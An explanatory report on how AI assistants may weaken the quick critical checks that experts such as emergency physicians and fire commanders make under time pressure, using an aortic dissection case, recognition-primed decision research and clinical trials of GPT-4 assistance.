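# How AI assistance affects critical checks in time-pressured expert decisions

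## The question and the terms it needs

Doctors, pilots, fire commanders and control-room operators often have only seconds or minutes to decide. Those with experience usually recognise the situation as a familiar kind, choose the action that usually goes with it, and test that action briefly before or while they carry it out. They rarely list options and compare them. The psychologist Gary Klein described this pattern in his recognition-primed decision (RPD) model. Some of these experts can now also consult a conversational assistant, a system built on a large language model that takes questions in ordinary language and answers in prose. The assistant can describe the situation before the expert has formed a view of it. The concern is that this weakens the brief test on which fast expert decisions depend.

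### A chest pain with two explanations

An emergency physician is about to see a man in his fifties with sudden, severe chest pain. It looks like a heart attack, in which a clot blocks an artery of the heart, and doctors usually respond by quickly giving anti-clotting drugs. A much rarer cause is aortic dissection, a tear in the inner layer of the aorta, the body's largest artery. Blood forces its way between the layers of the artery's wall, and the artery may burst. According to *Development and validation of identification models for aortic dissection*, the standard two-drug antiplatelet treatment for a suspected heart attack can be fatal in a dissection. Doctors should therefore consider dissection before giving these drugs, as the NSW Agency for Clinical Innovation advises in *Aortic dissection*.

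One quick check for aortic dissection is to feel the pulse and measure the blood pressure in both arms, because a tear that reaches the artery to one arm can lower the pressure there. The result is only weak evidence, however. HSSIB's *Delayed recognition of acute aortic dissection*, an inquiry by England's health-safety investigator into one man's death, cites a difference of more than 20 mmHg between the arms in 30% of dissections not caused by injury, and some difference in 19% of the general population. If both figures use the same cut-off, a normal result multiplies the odds of a dissection by 0.70/0.81, or about 0.86, which would lower odds of 1 to 20 to about 1 to 23.

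In the same case with an AI assistant, the physician reads the assistant's summary, "probable heart attack", before she meets the patient. The summary is based on the triage note, the heart tracing and the first blood results. After reading it, she may skip measuring blood pressure in the second arm, or she may measure it, find matching readings and be more reassured than the readings justify.

The death that HSSIB investigated shows the same danger without AI. A fit 54-year-old man felt sudden chest pain while lifting weights, and by the time he got home it had moved to his back. The ambulance crew found strong pulses at both wrists and similar blood pressure in both arms, though they took the two readings 19 minutes apart. They agreed that "everything pointed to muscular pain" but took him to hospital to rule out a heart attack. There the muscular explanation passed from the triage nurse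 to a cubicle nurse, an advanced care practitioner and a junior doctor. The practitioner had doubts because pressing on or moving the patient did not reproduce the pain, but the plan was still to send him home if the remaining tests came back normal. A very high D-dimer (a blood marker of clotting) and his worsening condition stopped the discharge. About three hours after he arrived, a medical registrar who had seen a similar case suspected dissection and asked for the blood pressure in both arms to be measured again. The readings were now 123 and 100 mmHg. A scan confirmed the tear, and he died before he could reach surgery.

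### Frames and checks

A frame is the decision maker's working account of what kind of situation this is, and it determines what they treat as relevant. A clinician who thinks a patient has a muscle strain will treat a normal heart tracing as conclusive, while one who suspects an aortic dissection will give the same tracing little weight. HSSIB cites registry data in which 31% of patients with a tear in the first part of the aorta had a normal tracing. Psychologists also use "framing" to describe how the wording of two options affects the choice between them. In this report, a frame has a broader effect because it determines which options the decision maker considers at all.

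A check is anything the decision maker does to test a frame or a planned action before or while acting on it. Examples include measuring the second arm, asking the patient what the first few seconds of the pain felt like, and imagining what will happen if the drug is given and the diagnosis is wrong.

The value of a check depends on what it is meant to test. The ambulance crew measured blood pressure in both arms as a routine for chest pain. They also noted no evidence of an abdominal aneurysm, which is a different condition from the dissection the registrar suspected about four hours later. She ordered the same measurement because of that suspicion and requested an urgent scan once she had the result. The two measurements would look identical in a log of procedures. To learn whether experts still make critical checks when they use an assistant, researchers have to find out what the expert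 was testing for and what result would have changed the plan.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

The worry about AI assistants combines three claims, any of which can be true while the others are false: the assistant speeds up framing, faster framing means fewer or weaker checks, and weaker checks lead to worse decisions.

Speed is the easiest to establish. Researchers can give comparable experts the same cases, assign the assistant at random and record when each expert first commits to a working diagnosis. This time has to include reading the assistant's output and questioning it, because a summary that takes a minute to read will slow down a physician who would have recognised the pattern in ten seconds.

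To show that framing a case faster makes experts check less, a study must record what they ask, examine and order between forming the frame and acting on it, and whether any of it could have overturned the frame. It must also separate the effect of having a frame early from the assistant's other effects. Physicians with an assistant might check less because they had a frame early, because they trust the machine that supplied it, or because the text already listed some reassuring findings. Giving them the same summary at different times would isolate the effect of timing. Faster framing could also lead to more checks, since a physician who saves two minutes on the notes may spend that time with the patient.

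Testing whether weaker checks make decisions worse requires cases with a known right answer, including some in which the frame is wrong, because dropping a check does not harm the decision when the frame is right. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives a reason not to assume that weaker checks lead to worse decisions. Gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as cognitive biases do, and training aimed only at the biases has brought inconsistent benefit. A physician who does not know that dissection patients can have matching pressures gains little by measuring more carefully. Checks also delay treatment for patients who really are having a heart attack, and scanning everyone with chest pain would expose many people to radiation without benefit.

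A check can reveal the right diagnosis even when the doctor's frame, here the working diagnosis, is wrong. *A missed diagnosis of acute aortic syndrome* (Schönbeck, Björkelund and colleagues, 2025) covers 630,275 emergency visits in Sweden and reports 98 cases of acute aortic syndrome, the group of conditions that includes aortic dissection. Doctors initially missed 16 of them, and in 7 of those 16 the working diagnosis was acute coronary syndrome, meaning a heart attack or a closely related condition. The working diagnosis was also wrong in 10 of the 82 cases that doctors caught, but a scan ordered from the emergency department revealed the aortic disease.

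The missed patients waited a median of 19 hours for the diagnosis, against 2 hours for the rest. The effect of the delay on mortality is less clear. At 90 days, 38% of the missed patients had died, against 18% of the rest, but the group was so small that chance could explain the difference. Patients who died within 30 days had received their diagnosis sooner than those who survived (a median of 65 minutes against 120), perhaps because the sickest patients get a scan first, though chance could explain this difference too. Hospital records will therefore rarely show whether weaker checks harm patients, so most of the evidence has to come from experiments where the correct answer is known.

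### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing information oneself. It produces two kinds of error, and *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) gives their usual definitions. A commission error is following wrong advice from the machine. The physician makes one if she gives the anti-clotting drug because the summary reads "probable heart attack", even though the patient has just told her that the pain moved to his back. An omission error is failing to act or notice something because the machine gave no prompt. The physician makes one if she never asks whether the pain has moved because the summary doesn't mention it. Omission errors are harder to spot afterwards, since every sentence in the summary may have been true.

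The concept comes from aviation. In the 1990s, computers in airliner cockpits were increasingly monitoring engines, managing routes and proposing actions. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, in research linked to NASA, asked whether crews still cross-checked what the computers showed them. They and their colleagues tested pilots in simulators, and students on simpler flight-like tasks, with aids that occasionally failed. Sometimes the aid failed to report an event, and sometimes it gave a wrong instruction that other instruments contradicted. The distinction between omission and commission errors follows from that design. The design also assumes that the correct reading is already on the panel and easy to check, which is often not true in other settings. In the emergency department, the correct reading may not exist until somebody measures blood pressure in the patient's other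 arm.

Anchoring is staying too close to the first answer one meets, whether it is one's own or the machine's. HSSIB found it, with no machine involved, in the care of the 54-year-old man, where each of four assessments began from the gym, the faded pain and a patient who looked well. Automation bias can occur even when the machine's answer does not come first. A physician who already suspects a dissection but drops the idea on reading the machine's summary has deferred to the machine without anchoring on it. When the machine's answer does come first, the expert's behaviour alone will not show whether the cause is anchoring or automation bias. Holding back the assistant's answer until the expert has formed a view should reduce anchoring on the machine, but it does not stop her from deferring to the answer once it appears or from anchoring on a wrong idea of her own.

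### How an assistant differs from an alarm or a risk score

An alarm sounds when one measured quantity reaches a threshold. A risk score uses fixed inputs to address one fixed question. The aortic dissection detection risk score, for example, gives one point each for a high-risk medical history, high-risk pain and high-risk findings on examination. At 0 or 1 points, a negative D-dimer test rules out a dissection; in all other cases, the patient should have a scan. Schönbeck and colleagues applied this rule retrospectively to the 59 patients whose records allowed it, and 55 of them would have been sent for a scan.

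However, a risk score only assesses the disease it was designed for, so a doctor has to think of dissection before she can use a dissection score. The practitioner who saw the 54-year-old man calculated a risk score for a clot in the lung. The score was correctly zero, but the man had a different disease.

A conversational assistant can supply the frame itself. Sánchez contrasts laboratory analysers and monitors, which supply data for the clinician to interpret, with current AI systems, whose interpretations and suggestions enter the clinician's deliberation directly. In *LLM Forensic Evaluation*, Nias, Aryal and colleagues discuss language models that summarise situations and propose actions under time limits. They argue that many of the risks lie in how an answer is framed and trusted rather than in plain factual error, because a fluent, confident paragraph can leave out a critical assumption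 and still be plausible.

The expert can also ask an assistant anything, so nobody can test every possible input in advance, as a hospital can with a three-point score. Her question may also assume a diagnosis. Asking what dose to give for this heart attack invites an answer about heart attacks. But being able to ask anything could also help her. If she asks what else could be causing the pain, and which of the possible causes would kill the patient first, the assistant may suggest dissection within seconds. In the English case, dissection came up because one registrar happened to remember an earlier patient.

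### Deadlines, workload and haste

Time pressure means a deadline set by events. Schönbeck and colleagues, for example, cite a 1–2% rise in mortality for every hour an acute aortic syndrome goes untreated. Workload is the amount a person has to handle at once. Haste is hurrying when no deadline demands it, as when a physician skips checking the second arm on a quiet evening because the summary reads well. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article in the patient-safety trade press, lists heavier workloads and increasing time pressure separately among the conditions that lead people to let technology determine what they do. Extra staff or shorter notes can ease a workload, and training may restrain haste, but no rota or software can change a deadline set by the disease.

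On the evening the 54-year-old man arrived, the shift log showed no staffing gaps and the department was not under particular pressure. His deadline was still severe, but the staff did not know of it because they thought he had a muscle strain, which has no deadline. The frame determines how much time staff think they have. A physician working from "probable heart attack" hurries to give the drug, while one working from "possible dissection" hurries to get the scan. An assistant that supplies the frame therefore also supplies a sense of how much time there is for checking. Even when the diagnosis is right, people estimate the deadline differently. The intensive care consultant that night estimated mortality at 10% an hour, several times the figure in the Swedish paper, and on that basis sent the patient off without a doctor or drugs to control his blood pressure.

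In the United States the distinction has legal weight. A 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the limits of the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software intended for time-critical decisions is still regulated as a device, as the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory notes in *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*. The FDA reasons that professionals using such software may not be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently. But the agency has not said when a decision counts as time-critical, as the law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). A hospital that wants an assistant for chest-pain patients therefore has no clear rule for telling whether the decisions involved are time-critical.

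### Who decides what

The purchaser, such as a hospital, airline or fire service, decides whether experts get an assistant, for which tasks, and what evidence the supplier must provide first. Figures on the model's accuracy are not enough because, as Sánchez argues, they do not show that clinicians reason more accurately when they use the model. The designer decides when the assistant gives its output, whether it offers one diagnosis, several or only the findings, and how many clicks it takes to get from the summary to the original note. Trainers choose which checks people practise until they can do them under time pressure, and who in the team carries them out.

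That leaves the expert to decide whether and when to ask, and whether to measure the second arm. She decides last, with the least time, and the others' decisions have already narrowed her options. If a summary omits that the pain moved to the back, she will notice only if she has a reason and enough time to open the note or ask the patient. Telling her to be vigilant is a poor substitute for getting the earlier decisions right. The roles also overlap. A hospital that writes its own instructions for a general-purpose model is a designer as well as a purchaser, and it takes on the designer's duty to test what it has built.

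## Finding the checks that experienced decision makers already make

A hospital has to know which checks its doctors make without an AI assistant before it can tell whether the assistant weakens them. Asking the doctors directly rarely works, because experts make many checks in a few seconds without thinking of them as checks, and some do not even think of themselves as making decisions. ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*, an introduction to Gary Klein's work, recounts his first interview with a fire chief. The chief warned Klein that the interview would be short because he did not make decisions. He said he followed protocol, but it turned out that nobody had written the protocol down.

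### What fire commanders reported

Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco avoided this difficulty by asking fire officers about particular incidents. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988) reports their interviews with 26 officers in Ohio and Indianapolis, who averaged 23 years of experience and all had at least 12. The officers described 32 incidents that had been unusual or difficult to command. Nearly all were fires, and 19 had happened in the year before the interviews.

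The researchers identified 156 decision points in these accounts, moments at which the commander could have done something else. At 127 of them, the commanders recognised the situation and did what usually works in such situations. They compared options at 18, or under 12%, and had to invent a course of action at the other 11. They spent less than a minute on 78% of the decisions. The researchers had expected commanders to compare only two options at a time, and had thought even this a radical idea, because in standard decision theory people score a full set of options on every relevant dimension.

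Commanders compared options more often in the one case where they lacked experience. An oil tank at a pumping station had ruptured and caught fire in midwinter, and the small-town departments that responded had never seen anything like it. Their commanders compared options at 8 of 22 decision points, against 10 of 134 in all the other incidents. Containing the fire took a week, and they succeeded largely by bringing in consultants who had fought such fires before. ShadowBox Training gives the study's total as 134 decision points, which excludes this fire. Excluding it raises the share decided by recognition from 81% to 87%.

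The 81% needs some care because the interviewers' method pushes up the share of decisions made without comparison. When an officer could think of no alternative, the interviewers suggested one, or asked what a foolish novice might have done, and still counted the moment as a decision point. *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993) gives lower figures from later studies of non-routine decisions. Experienced fire commanders relied on recognition for 58% of these decisions and novices for 46%. The share was 42% among trainee tank platoon leaders and 60% among design engineers, who were under no time pressure.

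A more important limitation here is that the researchers timed only how long commanders took to choose an action. They left out the time spent working out what was happening, which they later said was often the most important part. The study therefore cannot show how long experts spend forming a frame, which is the part of the decision an assistant would speed up.

### Where checks occur in a recognition-primed decision

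In the recognition-primed decision model, an expert who recognises a situation also knows which goals are realistic, which cues matter, what to expect next and which action is typical. When the emergency physician recognises a heart attack, her goal is to get blood flowing through the blocked artery. The cues that matter are the pain, the heart tracing and the blood tests. She expects the tracing to change and the blood markers of heart damage to rise. The typical action is to give anti-clotting drugs.

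Klein's 1993 chapter describes three variants of the model. In a simple match, the expert recognises the situation and acts. In a slower variant, the expert imagines the action before taking it, and changes or drops it if it would fail. In the most complex variant, the expert is also unsure what the situation is, and so looks for more information or starts the assessment again. Klein's later versions of the model treat diagnosing the situation as a separate variant.

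Checks can occur at several points in this sequence, and the earliest is when the physician judges whether the case is typical. If the patient says the pain was worst in the first second, the physician may sense that this is slightly odd for a heart attack, where pain more often builds up. She then has a reason to ask more before settling on a diagnosis.

Decision makers can also check their reading of a situation by noticing when their expectations fail. One of the fire commanders led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the seat of the fire, at the back. The water had little effect, and he then noticed that the house was becoming intensely hot and very quiet. He didn't know why, but he ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed less than a minute after they left. The main fire was in the basement, where the water could not reach it and the floor muffled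 the noise. In the chest-pain case, the equivalent failed expectation would be a tracing that stays normal while the patient is still in severe pain, or pain that moves to the back.

Just before acting, an expert may run a mental simulation of the plan. The fireground report describes a semi-conscious woman hanging from the metal supports of a road sign after jumping from an overpass. The commander first considered the standard rescue harness, but it fastens from the front and she was lying face down. He imagined his crew turning her over and saw that it would endanger them all. He rejected a second device for the same reason, could not think of another way to use it, and settled on a ladder belt, which fastens from behind. This took him less than a minute. But his simulation did not account for the belt's size. Ladder belts are made to fit firefighters in thick coats, and as the crew guided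 the woman down, she slipped through the belt and fell into the arms of the crew below.

Mental simulation, as Klein describes it, tests whether an action will work in the situation the expert believes she is in. If that belief is wrong, the action can pass the test and still do harm. For example, a physician who believes her patient has a blocked artery will find nothing wrong when she imagines giving anti-clotting drugs. The drugs could do harm if the patient has a torn aorta instead, and she tests her diagnosis only if she imagines that case too. Anyone listing an expert group's checks should therefore record whether each one tests the action or the frame, meaning the expert's belief about the situation.

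Checking can also continue after the action has begun. At a fire in a plastics factory, the commander directed his hoses at the source of the smoke and waited for it to turn white, which should happen within 30 to 60 seconds if the water is hitting the fire. When it had not turned white after about 30 seconds, he began to doubt that he knew where the fire was. He could still move the hoses, but the physician cannot take the drug back once the patient has swallowed it, so her checks have to come earlier.

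Klein and colleagues predicted from the fireground interviews that decision aids offering options would go unused or make performance worse under time pressure, and that aids helping people understand the situation would improve it. They did not test this hypothesis. An assistant that summarises the patient's condition follows their advice, but it also takes over the part of the decision in which the expert would notice that a case is atypical.

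### Deciding whether there is time to check

Recognition alone does not explain how experts decide when to stop and think. *Metarecognition in Time-Stressed Decision Making* (Cohen, Freeman and Wolf, 1996) addresses this with the recognition/metacognition model (metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking), in which experts think critically to check what they have recognised and correct any faults in it. *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making* (Cohen, Freeman and Thompson, 1998) explains the model in more detail, drawing on interviews with naval officers about nine incidents in which an officer had to decide whether to fire on an aircraft or vessel whose intentions were unclear.

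In this model, the expert uses a "quick test" to decide whether to think further. The expert should do so only if the delay is safe enough, a mistake would have serious consequences, and something about the situation is unusual or uncertain. Otherwise, the expert should act at once. Experienced officers used the details of the case to judge the available time more precisely than others did, and they were quicker to sense a mismatch with familiar patterns.

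The fireground interviews show that experts can misjudge how much checking they have time for. At a fire in the lower basement of a restaurant, one commander went down alone to look before ordering hoses, because he thought this would be faster. He then had to find his way out, climb several flights of stairs and lead the crew back down while the fire grew. Another commander, at a factory, judged the time well. He began to walk round the building, but when he saw flames coming through a wall, he stopped his inspection to attack them.

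If the quick test leaves room for thought, the expert looks for three kinds of fault. The case of the 54-year-old man with the torn aorta, from the HSSIB inquiry, has all of them:

- A gap is missing evidence on the question that matters. A normal heart tracing told the staff something about his heart and little about his aorta.
- A conflict is evidence that points the other way. The practitioner pressed on the supposedly strained muscle and moved the patient, and neither reproduced the pain.
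- An unreliable assumption is an unexamined belief on which the conclusion depends. Anyone reassured by the similar pressures in his two arms was assuming that matching readings make a tear unlikely, and that readings taken 19 minutes apart can be compared.

The expert can respond by collecting more information, searching memory, or changing an assumption to see what follows. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an unidentified aircraft that appeared on a US warship's radar in the Gulf of Sidra, off Libya. It flew towards the ship and ignored radio warnings. The officer in charge of the ship's tactical response suspected an attack, but then the aircraft began to circle, and it was sending out no radar signals. He could explain the missing signals as part of an attack only by assuming that the aircraft's radar had broken. His captain considered a different story, in which a friendly aircraft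 with a broken radio was flying the triangular pattern that returning aircraft used to identify themselves. This story also required an assumption, that the pilot was flying the pattern badly. The captain judged it more plausible but kept watching the aircraft, with weapons ready in case he was wrong, and his story turned out to be right.

Neither man dropped his story as soon as he met conflicting evidence. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, since even the correct explanation rarely fits every observation. The danger is that an expert can explain away one awkward fact after another. They compare this to stretching a spring, which eventually snaps back, and advise reviewing the whole story and asking how many unlikely assumptions it now needs. The practitioner who could not reproduce the man's pain kept the muscular explanation despite that one awkward fact.

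The officers' questions also depended on their experience. Less experienced officers tended to focus on an aircraft's speed, height, distance and direction. More experienced ones also asked why the country concerned would attack, why it would send this kind of aircraft, and whether the aircraft could have located the ship. For example, an aircraft that turns towards a ship and speeds up looks hostile, but it may still be too far away to have detected the ship, which a newcomer would not know to check.

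The quick test can fail when the wrong frame fits well. For the emergency physician, a short delay is usually acceptable and a mistake could be fatal, so she thinks further only if something strikes her as odd. Nothing will seem odd about a dissection that looks exactly like a heart attack. A routine check, such as asking every patient with chest pain how it began, covers these cases because she makes it whether or not she suspects anything. A list of an expert group's checks should therefore note which are routine and which depend on suspicion.

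### When a surprise changes the frame

A third account describes what people do once they notice the surprise. Gary Klein's *Data-Frame Theory*, a short statement on his website, describes making sense of a situation as fitting data into a frame and fitting a frame around the data. People use the frame to explain the data they have and to guide their search for more. Klein introduced the theory in 2006 with Brian Moon and Robert Hoffman, and published it in full in a 2007 paper with Jennifer Phillips and others, according to the blog Commoncog.

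A person uses data that fit the frame to fill it in, but data that conflict with it can lead her to question it. She can then replace the frame, or keep it and explain the data away, as when a physician attributes a low blood pressure reading in one arm to a badly fitted cuff. Keeping the frame is often right, because cuffs do sometimes fit badly. Checking the cuff and measuring again takes a minute and would help her choose.

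The fireground interviews include a laundry-chute fire in which the commander replaced his frame. He saw flames spreading up the chute of a four-storey apartment building and judged that he could contain them. He sent crews upstairs to get above the fire, but they reported that it had already passed them. Back at the front of the building, he saw smoke coming from under the roof. He concluded that the fire had reached the top floor and was moving along the corridor, so he called for more crews and switched to getting people out. The front stairs had meant little to him while he was fighting a fire in the chute, but now he had to keep them clear because they were the main escape route.

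According to a reader's comment in *How Experts Sensemake*, a discussion on Commoncog's forum, experts and novices construct, question, elaborate and replace frames in exactly the same ways. A forum comment is weak evidence for such a strong claim. If it is true, experts check better mainly because they know more about what to expect, and a novice in the hot, quiet house would have had no reason to be surprised. An organisation could not then preserve checking just by telling people to question their frames, because they would also need enough experience of ordinary cases to notice an unusual one.

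### When experts' own checks fail

Experts working without an assistant also miss things, so a fair test of an assistant has to compare it with what they actually do. In 2009 Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his research on the errors of intuition, wrote a paper about when expert intuition can be trusted. They agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for cues to predict outcomes, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those regularities through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They also warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

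The same person can meet these conditions for one judgement and fail them for another. A fire commander who points a hose at the wrong place finds out within a minute, and he has fought hundreds of house fires. An emergency physician sees many heart attacks, and later tests usually confirm or correct her diagnosis. But she rarely sees an aortic dissection. In the Swedish study, only about one emergency visit in 6,400 was for an acute aortic syndrome, so a physician who sees 2,000 patients a year would meet one roughly every three years. If she misses it, another department may make the correct diagnosis many hours later, and she may never hear of it. She may therefore be right to trust her sense that a patient is having a heart attack but not her sense that a patient doesn't have a dissection, even though the two may feel the same to her.

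Premature closure is a common failure in which a doctor accepts a diagnosis and stops considering others before there is enough evidence for it. The opening chapter of the 1993 book describes a banker who woke with agonising pain in his jaw. An emergency physician suspected stress. A dentist found two worn fillings and replaced them, and a root-canal specialist treated a third tooth. The attacks grew worse until a neurologist, within five minutes, recognised trigeminal neuralgia, a disorder of the nerve that carries feeling from the face. The dentist had found real faults in the teeth, which made it easy to stop looking for other causes. But the neurologist also relied on quick recognition, so slowing everyone down would not have been a complete remedy.

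Fire commanders are similarly prone to fixating on a plan that is no longer working. In the fireground report, Klein and colleagues note that commanders tend to fight a fire for too long because they are reluctant to give up on putting it out. One commander did give up a burning high-rise and several neighbouring buildings to stop the fire at the alleys, although a subordinate objected sharply. At the plastics factory, a captain on the roof correctly reported that the fire was getting out of hand, but the commander, who had not worked with him before, gave the report too little weight until the captain climbed down and repeated it in person.

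Mental simulation can even strengthen a wrong frame. Klein and colleagues discuss an Israeli general who had to decide how to respond to a Libyan airliner that had entered Israeli-controlled airspace in 1973. The airliner seemed to prepare to land, then turned away to the west. The general tried to imagine why a legitimate pilot would do this. He could not think of a reason, and he took that failure as evidence that the flight was not legitimate. His forces brought it down, and more than 100 people died on what proved to be a lost passenger flight. Klein writes that even with hindsight it is hard to name a better strategy, but a colleague who could think of an innocent explanation might have changed the outcome.

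### How far to trust the interviews

Most of this evidence comes from people describing, sometimes years later, what went through their minds in a few seconds. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often cannot observe their own mental processes and instead give explanations that sound plausible. Officers might also have said what they thought the interviewers wanted to hear.

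Klein and colleagues replied in the fireground report that people remember unusual events better than routine ones, and that they had asked officers to recreate what they saw, heard and thought at a given moment rather than explain why they acted. They had also looked first for deliberate comparison of options, so an officer eager to please would have reported it. But the officers firmly denied it, even when interviewers suggested options to them. This is a stronger reply to the concern that interviewers led the officers than to the concern that the officers misremembered. The researchers acknowledged this weakness and offered the interviews as a source of hypotheses rather than firm evidence for the model.

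In the 1993 book, Klein argued more firmly that nobody can prove a negative and that the burden of proof lies with those who think experts compare options unconsciously. His argument doesn't settle whether experts do this, and a better response is to watch people while they decide. Calderwood, Crandall and Baynes came closer to this in *Protocol Analysis of Expert/Novice Command Decision Making during Simulated Fire Ground Incidents*, which studied expert and novice commanders during simulated fires.

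People find it harder to recall their checks than their choices. The officer who left the hot, quiet house did not know what had alerted him and credited a "sixth sense". The researchers inferred that it was the mismatch between the heat and the silence. Hindsight also distorts memory, since someone who knows that the fire was in the basement will remember the silence as more striking than it seemed at the time. People may also report checks they were supposed to make but skipped. Interviews are therefore a good way to find candidate checks, but an organisation still has to observe whether its staff make them.

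### Listing a group's checks

Klein's team developed its fireground interview into the critical decision method. Before introducing an assistant, an organisation can use the same interview to list its experts' checks. Each fireground interview took about two hours, and analysing each incident took another three to seven. At that rate, 12 interviews covering one incident each would take about 24 hours of the experts' time and 36 to 84 hours of analysis. The team found that a single interviewer struggled to follow the story and the sequence of events at once, so it is better to send two and record the conversation.

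The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose recent incidents that demanded expertise. Include some in which the first frame was wrong and the expert caught it, some in which nobody caught it in time, and some in which it was right, because experts make checks in those cases too.
2. Let the expert tell the whole story without interruption. The fireground interviewers found that this made them listeners rather than interrogators and improved cooperation.
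3. Go through the story again and build a timeline, noting what the expert could see and hear at each point. Compare it with logs or records where they exist.
4. At each decision, ask about the goal, the information and how far the expert trusted it, and what a less experienced colleague might have done. To bring out the checks, also ask what the expert expected to happen next, what she did to find out, and what result would have changed the plan.
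5. Record the cue that set off each check, what the check tested and how long it took. If the expert can name no result that would have changed the plan, the act may have been a routine that tested nothing at the time.

The table shows an example of such a list. The two fireground entries come from the report by Klein and colleagues. The chest-pain entries are illustrative, and a hospital would have to replace their rough times with its own measurements.

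| Cue that triggers the check | Check | What it tests | Result that would change the plan | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water is hitting the apparent source of the smoke | Watch for the smoke to turn white | Frame: where the fire is | The smoke stays dark | 30–60 |
| The victim is face down and the harness fastens from the front | Imagine the crew turning her over | Action: whether the harness will work | Turning her would endanger her or the crew | Under 60, including the other options |
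| Any patient with severe chest pain (routine) | Ask how the pain began and whether it has moved | Frame: whether this is a heart attack | Worst at the first moment, or now in the back | 15 |
| She is about to order anti-clotting drugs | Imagine giving them to a patient with a torn aorta | Frame: whether it is safe to act on | She has found nothing that counts against a tear | 5 |
| Something suggests a tear | Measure blood pressure in both arms, one straight after the other | Frame: whether blood flow to one arm is reduced | A clear difference (matching readings prove little) | 90 |

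Observers need to time the checks because experts are bad at estimating how long they take. When the fire commanders said "immediately", the researchers could only record it as under a minute. That is too coarse, because a deadline may leave time for a five-second check but not a fifty-second one. Observers can time checks in a simulator or on an ordinary shift, without an AI assistant present. They can't see what someone is thinking, so in the imagined case of the torn aorta they would have to ask the physician to think aloud, or stop the simulation and ask what she is considering.

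It also helps to interview a few less experienced staff about similar incidents. Checks that both groups make probably come from training or protocol, and the organisation may already have them in writing. It is least likely to have a record of the checks that only experienced staff make, so it could lose those without noticing.

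## Tracing where a conversational assistant enters the decision

Once an organisation has listed the checks its experts make, it can ask whether an assistant would replace each one, prompt it or leave it unchanged. The answer depends largely on when in the decision the expert sees the assistant's text. Organisations usually give assistants to people in a hurry to save them time, but the trials provide only patchy evidence that assistants do so.

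### Whether an assistant saves time

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). All of them could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The physicians with GPT-4 took a median of 519 seconds per case and the others 565. After adjustment for differences between physicians and cases, the saving was 82 seconds. The 95% confidence interval ran from a saving of 195 seconds to a loss of 31, so GPT-4 may have saved no time. Median scores for diagnostic reasoning were also similar (76% with GPT-4 and 74% without).

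The trial was a poor test of whether physicians drop checks, because all of them had to list three possible diagnoses on the answer sheet, with the findings for and against each. They had to look for contrary evidence whether or not they would have done so on a shift.

*Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a second trial, in which physicians with GPT-4 took longer. Between November 2023 and April 2024, 92 physicians worked through up to five cases. The researchers released the information in stages and asked mainly what to do for the patient. Physicians with GPT-4 averaged 802 seconds per case, against 690 without it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. They also scored 6.5 percentage points higher. The researchers suggest that consulting GPT-4 may have served as a "time out" in which physicians considered the patient's circumstances.

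The journal version of the second trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, reports that 5.4 points of the advantage remained after adjusting for time, so the extra minutes explain little of it. Longer answers explain more, since graders gave credit for right answers and did not deduct for wrong ones. Adjusting for length cut the advantage to 3.7 points. The paper proposes adding a group of physicians who are told to stop and consider other factors without a model, to separate the effect of pausing from the effect of the model's advice.

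*Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review, points out that the two trials differed in their tasks, information and scoring, any of which could explain the different results. Both trials are also dated, since they tested a model released in early 2023 and only 24% of the physicians in the second trial used such models every week.

More recent studies find large time savings on some tasks and none on others. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (2026) found that pharmacists took an average of 2.33 minutes to review a prescription when working alone and 1.12 minutes with a language model. In *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), physicians' average time per case fell from 479 seconds to 163. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department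 Discharge Documentation* (2025) reports that the median time for writing a discharge note fell from 69.5 seconds to 32. But *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a small trial at Kyoto University Hospital, found that doctors who edited AI drafts were not reliably faster at discharge summaries and took longer to write referrals.

Most of these tasks involve reading or writing documents, which is quite different from diagnosing a patient who may be dying. Total time per case also doesn't show how quickly someone settles on a frame. If a physician adopted "probable heart attack" within five seconds and then questioned the assistant for three minutes, the case would be recorded as a slow decision. It is therefore still unclear whether assistants speed up framing.

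### What an assistant can change at each stage

In the recognition-primed decision model, cues, expectations and a typical action come to mind almost together, but separating them shows where an assistant's text can enter the decision. The table separates them for the physician and her chest-pain patient. Its entries are predictions that an organisation would have to test with its own staff and assistant.

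| Stage | What the assistant can supply | Check it could replace | Check it could prompt | Check it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing cues | A summary of the notes, heart tracing and blood results | Reading the original triage note | Asking about a symptom nobody recorded | Looking at the patient |
| Framing | A probable diagnosis | Judging whether the case is typical | Considering a torn aorta as well as a clot | Hearing how the patient tells the story |
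| Forming expectations | What the next test should show | Predicting the result herself | Comparing the result with the prediction | Noticing a change between tests |
| Choosing an action | A drug and a dose | Recalling the reasons against the drug | Asking about allergies and other medicines | Confirming that staff and equipment are ready |
| Simulating the action | A list of ways the plan could fail | Imagining the treatment carried out | Asking what the drug would do if the diagnosis is wrong | Watching the patient after treatment |

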